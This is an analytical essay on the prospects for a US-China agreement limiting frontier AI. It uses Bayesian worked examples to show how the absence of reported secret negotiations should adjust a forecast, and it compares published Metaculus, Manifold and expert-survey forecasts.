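Washington and Beijing both have strong reasons not to bargain over limits on AI. Washington wants to keep its lead, and Beijing has little reason to accept a cap that would keep it behind. American chip controls help preserve that lead. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says the controls keep China from competing at the cutting edge, and that China is unlikely to join an American-led AI project. One day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations.

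Scher and Thiergart want governments to prepare for agreements, but they concede that the United States may not need one in the short term if export controls and strong cybersecurity protect its lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, has said that America's adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace and that a mutual slowdown would be very hard to enforce. Trachtenberg (2025) goes further in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability while its rivals want to upset the existing order.

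If Trachtenberg's argument held, Washington and Moscow could not have signed the SALT and INF agreements, because their aims were opposed then too. Public pressure doesn't rule out private talks either, since the United States met secretly with Libya and Iran while keeping its sanctions on both. Washington could even offer to loosen its chip controls in exchange for concessions, because Xi wants them loosened. But Libya and Iran were bargaining over weapons they had not yet built, whereas China would have to restrain an industry that it already has and considers vital.

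The full headline of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) adds that readers shouldn't count the two leaders out either, which is about right. The objections make a detailed secret negotiation over caps on the most advanced models unlikely. They apply less strongly to a few exploratory conversations, or to talks on a narrower limit that would do little to weaken either country's position in the race, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

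## How much should a lack of reported negotiations change a forecast?

A lack of reported negotiations should usually lower a forecast of an AI agreement only slightly. In the worked example below, the chance that the United States and China will agree on binding limits within two years falls from 2.9 percent to about 2.2 percent. The drop would be much larger if journalists nearly always exposed hidden talks, but the historical cases give little reason to think they do.

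### Whether talks exist and whether they succeed

A forecaster has to estimate whether American and Chinese officials are holding secret talks on binding limits now, and whether the two governments will reach an agreement by a given date. The lack of credible published reports of such talks is evidence about whether they are happening. It changes the forecast of an agreement only because an agreement is more likely if talks have already started.

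Hidden talks preceded at least three of the eighteen landmark agreements, or 17 percent. We can't use this figure to estimate how often hidden talks lead to an agreement, because the count leaves out talks that failed.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If H means that hidden talks are under way and S means silence, the rule is:

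P(H | S) = P(S | H) × P(H) / [P(S | H) × P(H) + P(S | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the probability of hidden talks before considering the silence. P(S | H) is the probability of silence if the talks exist, and P(H | S) is the revised probability that they exist.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Before considering the lack of reports, the chance of hidden talks is 10 percent. If talks are happening, there is a 60 percent chance that no credible report appears. If they aren't, that chance is 95 percent rather than 100, because newspapers sometimes publish plausible reports of talks that don't exist.

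In 1,000 imaginary cases, hidden talks are under way in 100, and 60 of those go unreported. The other 900 cases have no hidden talks, and 855 of them have no report of any. That makes 915 cases without a report, and talks are under way in 60 of them, or 6.6 percent. The lack of a report therefore lowers the chance of hidden talks from 10 percent to 6.6 percent.

Now suppose that an agreement within two years has a 20 percent chance if hidden talks are under way and a 1 percent chance if they aren't. Before accounting for the lack of reports, the forecast is 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.01, or 2.9 percent. After accounting for it, the forecast is 0.0656 × 0.20 + 0.9344 × 0.01, or about 2.2 percent. If hidden talks would stay unreported only 10 percent of the time, the forecast would fall to about 1.2 percent. It could not fall below 1 percent with these inputs, because even if no talks are under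 way, they could still begin later.

The 1 percent figure in the example already reflects the absence of open negotiation over limits. The public knew of negotiations before 16 of the 18 landmark agreements, so a forecaster who sees no open negotiation should start with a low forecast. Lowering the result again because "nobody is negotiating" would count the same fact twice.

The calculation also assumes that unreported talks are as likely to succeed as reported ones. This could be wrong in either direction. Leaks might wreck talks, so those that stay secret would do better. If unreported talks succeeded 30 percent of the time and reported ones 5 percent, the average would still be 20 percent, but silence would leave the forecast at 2.9 percent. Talks might instead leak mainly when they are going well, because more officials become involved. If unreported talks succeeded 10 percent of the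 time and reported ones 35 percent, the forecast would fall to 1.6 percent. There are too few known cases to show which is closer to the truth.

### Which input matters most?

The example assumes that journalists report 40 percent of hidden talks while they are going on. Among the five well-documented cases the share was 20 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 0.5 to 72 percent. These are the results with the other inputs unchanged:

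| Share of hidden talks reported in time | Chance of hidden talks after silence | Chance of an agreement within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (lower end of the interval) | 10% | 2.9% |
| 20% (one case in five) | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| 40% (the example) | 6.6% | 2.2% |
| 72% (upper end of the interval) | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The top row allows for mistaken reports even when real talks are under way. With the historical share of 20 percent, a lack of reported negotiations lowers the forecast by only about a tenth.

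The next table varies one input at a time and gives the forecast before and after considering the silence.

| Input, with its value in the example | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that hidden talks exist (10%) | 2%: from 1.4% to 1.2% | 30%: from 6.7% to 5.0% |
| Chance of agreement if they do (20%) | 5%: from 1.4% to 1.3% | 40%: from 4.9% to 3.6% |
| Chance of agreement if they don't (1%) | 0.2%: from 2.2% to 1.5% | 5%: from 6.5% to 6.0% |
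| Chance of a mistaken report (5%) | 1%: from 2.9% to 2.2% | 20%: from 2.9% to 2.5% |
| Share of hidden talks reported (40%) | 0.5%: no change from 2.9% | 72%: from 2.9% to 1.6% |

The share of talks that journalists report has the largest effect on how far silence lowers the forecast. If they report 72 percent, silence cuts the forecast by almost half, and nothing else in the table produces a cut of more than a third. But the other inputs have more influence on the forecast itself, which ranges from 1.2 to 6.0 percent, so it is more useful to study whether the two governments want an agreement than to keep refining how we interpret silence.

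The count of past agreements can still help check these inputs. In the example, the chance of an agreement is 2.9 percent, and hidden talks that already exist account for 2.0 percentage points of that, or 69 percent. Historically, hidden talks preceded only 17 percent of landmark agreements, or 44 percent if all the doubtful cases count. If we keep the total at 2.9 percent but use those historical shares, silence lowers the forecast only to between 2.5 and 2.8 percent. The comparison is loose because most of the historical agreements followed years of open negotiation, but it suggests that the example overstates how much silence should lower the forecast.

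### Long silences and distant deadlines

A long period without reports is stronger evidence against hidden talks than a short one, but only against talks that would have lasted the whole period. Suppose the example's 40 percent is the share of hidden talks that journalists report within a year, and that the monthly risk of exposure is constant at about 4 percent. If mistaken reports also become more likely with time, a lack of reports lowers the forecast from 2.9 percent to 2.7 percent after three months, 2.2 percent after a year and 1.8 percent after two years.

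Hidden talks that began at the Washington summit in September 2026 would be about ten weeks old. At this rate, there would be about a 90 percent chance that nobody had reported them yet, and the lack of reports in 2025 would not be evidence against them. Kissinger and Dobrynin took only about four months to get from Kissinger's offer to an announcement. New talks can start at any time, so the chance that some are under way doesn't approach zero, however long we go without reports.

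A lack of reported talks matters less for distant deadlines because there is more time for talks to begin. Suppose the chance of an agreement within six months is 5 percent if hidden talks are under way now and 0.1 percent if they aren't. The lack of reports then lowers the forecast from 0.59 to 0.42 percent, a cut of more than a quarter. Over ten years, the two chances might be 30 and 15 percent, since most of the negotiating could start later. The lack of reports would then lower the forecast only from 16.5 to 16.0 percent.

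Open talks can also begin and finish quickly. Washington and Moscow announced the New START negotiation only a year before they signed the treaty, and Canada's public invitation led to the Mine Ban Treaty in 14 months. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the need to "engage in new areas of risk management" would grow as AI advanced, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He didn't say that these areas would include limits, but a dialogue that now covers incidents could later cover limits.

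A simple agreement needs even less time. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that a deal between Trump and Xi could be "like a one-page document", but is sceptical. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons came after months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. A forecaster who relied on those reports would have been surprised by it. But such a statement is much easier to agree on than a cap on training runs.

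If a question requires a verified treaty to be in force by a certain date, a lack of reported negotiations becomes nearly decisive evidence against it as the date approaches, because installing verification equipment and getting a legislature's consent take time and are hard to hide. A surprise announcement is still possible, but it wouldn't satisfy that question.

### Is silence itself suspicious?

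Silence lowers the chance that hidden talks exist. We would expect silence if governments were hiding talks, but it is even more likely if there are no talks to hide. In the example, silence has a probability of 60 percent with hidden talks and 95 percent without them.

If a report of hidden talks would make a forecaster more confident that they are happening, the lack of a report should make the forecaster less confident. In the example, a credible report would raise the chance of hidden talks from 10 percent to 47 percent, and silence would lower it to 6.6 percent. The chance of a report is 8.5 percent and the chance of silence is 91.5 percent, so the weighted average of the two results is the original 10 percent. If both results were above 10 percent, the forecaster should have started with a higher number.

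A lack of reports can be suspicious when there used to be many. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he correctly concluded that the work had become secret. Physicists had been publishing many such papers, and it was hard to think of an innocent reason for them all to stop. There is no comparable baseline for talks on binding AI limits, because officials had never been discussing them in public. Bessent has described most of his AI diplomacy on television, so it would be more suspicious if he suddenly refused to discuss it while continuing to meet his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, though they might just be focusing on tariffs.

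### How to respond to news

Each piece of news multiplies the odds that hidden talks exist by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the talks exist divided by its probability if they don't. The ratios below are again illustrative.

A flat denial should barely change the forecast, because officials are likely to issue one whether or not talks exist. If they would do so 90 percent of the time with hidden talks and 95 percent of the time without, a denial lowers the chance of hidden talks from 6.6 to 6.2 percent. A denial that disputes only a date or a name is more informative. If it is twice as likely when talks exist, it raises the chance to about 12 percent.

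Officials can also play down real results. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes US trade representative Jamieson Greer as saying the September summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". At about the same time, the two governments announced their AI dialogue and incident channel. Greer may have meant that neither was new, since officials had discussed both beforehand. Someone who took the remark literally would have missed the main results on AI.

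In the example, a credible leak about talks has a 40 percent chance of appearing if hidden talks exist and a 5 percent chance if they don't, so it is eight times as likely when they exist. Such a leak raises the chance of talks from 10 to 47 percent and the chance of an agreement from 2.9 to 9.9 percent. The calculation starts from 10 percent rather than 6.6 percent because the lower figure assumed that no talks had been reported. If the government then flatly denies the report, the chance of talks falls only to about 46 percent.

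Rumours should change a forecast less, particularly before summits. When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, there were rumours of an agreement on AI, but CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that no agreement emerged. If mistaken reports appeared 20 percent of the time rather than 5 percent, the same report would raise the chance of hidden talks to only 18 percent.

The response to a new technical working group should depend on what the group may do. Biden and Xi promised a working group on AI, but by April 2024 CNAS saw little progress in even defining it. Before the September 2026 summit, American officials wanted a group whose members had both technical expertise and the authority to negotiate, according to *Deep mutual distrust*. They got a discussion of AI during trade talks instead. A group without authority to negotiate may only hold the regular exchange of assessments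 and safety methods that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends and calls "not a negotiation at all".

The delegates' backgrounds help show what each government wants. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024 to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Technical experts on both sides would make it easier to discuss limits seriously, but they would be just as useful for discussing accidents. A public mandate to draft limits would be far more important than the delegates' backgrounds. It would show that the governments were negotiating openly, so the forecaster should raise the chance of an agreement directly instead of treating the mandate as a clue about hidden talks.

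A mediator's trip is weak evidence of hidden talks between the United States and China, because American and Chinese officials can meet whenever they like and so need a mediator less than the Americans and Iranians did. Suppose a leader from a third country visits both Washington and Beijing in 30 percent of the periods with hidden talks and 25 percent of those without. The ratio is 1.2, so such a trip raises the chance of talks from 6.6 to 7.8 percent. The ratio should be higher for an unexplained visit to Beijing by an official who advises the president on AI and has no other business there.

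Reports that rest on the same evidence should be counted only once. Suppose an unexplained flight doubles the odds of hidden talks, and a newspaper then reports that talks may be under way, but its only evidence is the flight. Multiplying the odds by two for the flight and again by eight for the story would be wrong, because the story adds almost no new evidence. Similarly, two newspapers that spoke to the same official should count as one source. If they had independent evidence, the second report would raise the chance of talks from 47 to 88 percent, so it is worth finding out whether their sources are independent.

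Forecasters can make the same mistake with the starting figure. Someone who chose 10 percent because Washington and Beijing now have an AI dialogue would count the dialogue twice by raising the figure for it later.

### What published forecasts predict

The most relevant published forecast comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. On 4 June 2026, its combined forecast from 144 people was a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would "reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029", where "frontier AI" means the most advanced systems. If a non-binding statement would count as an agreement, this number is not directly comparable with a forecast of binding limits.

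Older Metaculus questions cover a wider range of agreements. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* covers treaties that control or monitor AI development, so one that only required reporting could count. A nearly identical question asks whether the two countries will sign such a treaty. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* showed a 16 percent chance of their being party to one by 2030, but a 26 percent chance of their signing one before then.

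The order makes sense, because governments can sign a treaty and never ratify it, as the United States did with SALT II. But the ten-point gap is probably due more to the small number of people who answered the second question. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* had 19 forecasters and put the chance of a signature before 2030 at 35 percent.

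Manifold, where people bet with play money, has markets on both stricter and looser agreements. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires a formal, publicly announced halt to, or ban on, training or deploying systems above some threshold, with serious enforcement. Voluntary guidelines don't count. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) *AI Singularity (props)* includes a bet on a signed agreement between at least the United States and China that restricts research "to mitigate extinction risks". Another market requires only a joint statement or similar document committing the two governments to a shared benchmark for testing AI safety.

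| Forecast | Date | What must happen, and by when | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | June 2026 | US-China agreement to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | 9% |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | Both countries party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, by 2030 | 16% |
| Metaculus | August 2025 | Both countries sign such a treaty, before 2030 | 26% |
| Manifold | March 2026 | Signed agreement restricting frontier AI research, before 2027 | 6% |
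| Manifold | March 2026 | International moratorium with serious enforcement, before 2034 | 23% |
| Manifold | May 2026 | Joint US-China commitment to a shared safety benchmark, by the end of 2027 | 25% |

The Manifold figures deserve little weight. Only a few people had traded in the first two markets, and nobody had traded in the one on a safety benchmark, so its 25 percent is just the starting price. The 6 percent is also out of date. With less than four weeks of 2026 left and no reported draft, the chance of a signed agreement before 2027 must be far lower, even though Trump and Xi are due to meet in December.

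A prediction market from May 2026 shows how much a question's exact terms can matter. According to Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*, the Trump administration had to announce a communication channel, dialogue or other formal mechanism on AI safety, risk or governance by 22 May. Only a definitive announcement would count, not negotiations or expressions of openness. Trades worth $72 in total implied a chance of between 38 and 65 percent.

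China's Foreign Ministry announced that month that the presidents had agreed to set up an AI dialogue, and Bessent spoke of upcoming talks on "AI protocols" (aisafetychina, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). It is debatable whether this was a definitive American announcement. The White House removed any doubt in September, four months after the deadline. Two forecasters could therefore have expected the same events and still disagreed about the right price.

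Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, were pessimistic too. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports on 362 responses from 30 April to 16 June 2026. More than 80 percent of respondents expected AI governance in 2035 to be closer to fragmented than to coherent. Respondents most often chose a US-China agreement as the likeliest route to a binding multilateral framework, but Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* calls it "a dim prospect".

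These answers aren't probabilities of a US-China agreement. The survey form, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, requires a treaty to be in force by 2035, impose legally binding obligations on developing or deploying frontier AI, and include verification or enforcement that goes beyond voluntary reporting. The two governments could agree to limits well before they met all of those conditions. The sample also consisted mostly of people in North America whom CFR reached through its own network.

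All these forecasts predate the September summit, and the forecasters already knew that nobody had reported a negotiation over limits. Lowering Metaculus' 9 percent forecast for the whole period of silence would therefore count much of it twice, since only the silence since early June is new. If the chance that hidden talks were already under way accounted for between 17 and 44 percent of that forecast, and the example's other assumptions hold, the six months of silence since then would lower it to between 8.4 and 8.9 percent. Two other changes could each easily matter more than the silence. The new dialogue is a reason to raise the forecast a little, and having six fewer months to reach an agreement before 2029 is a reason to lower it.
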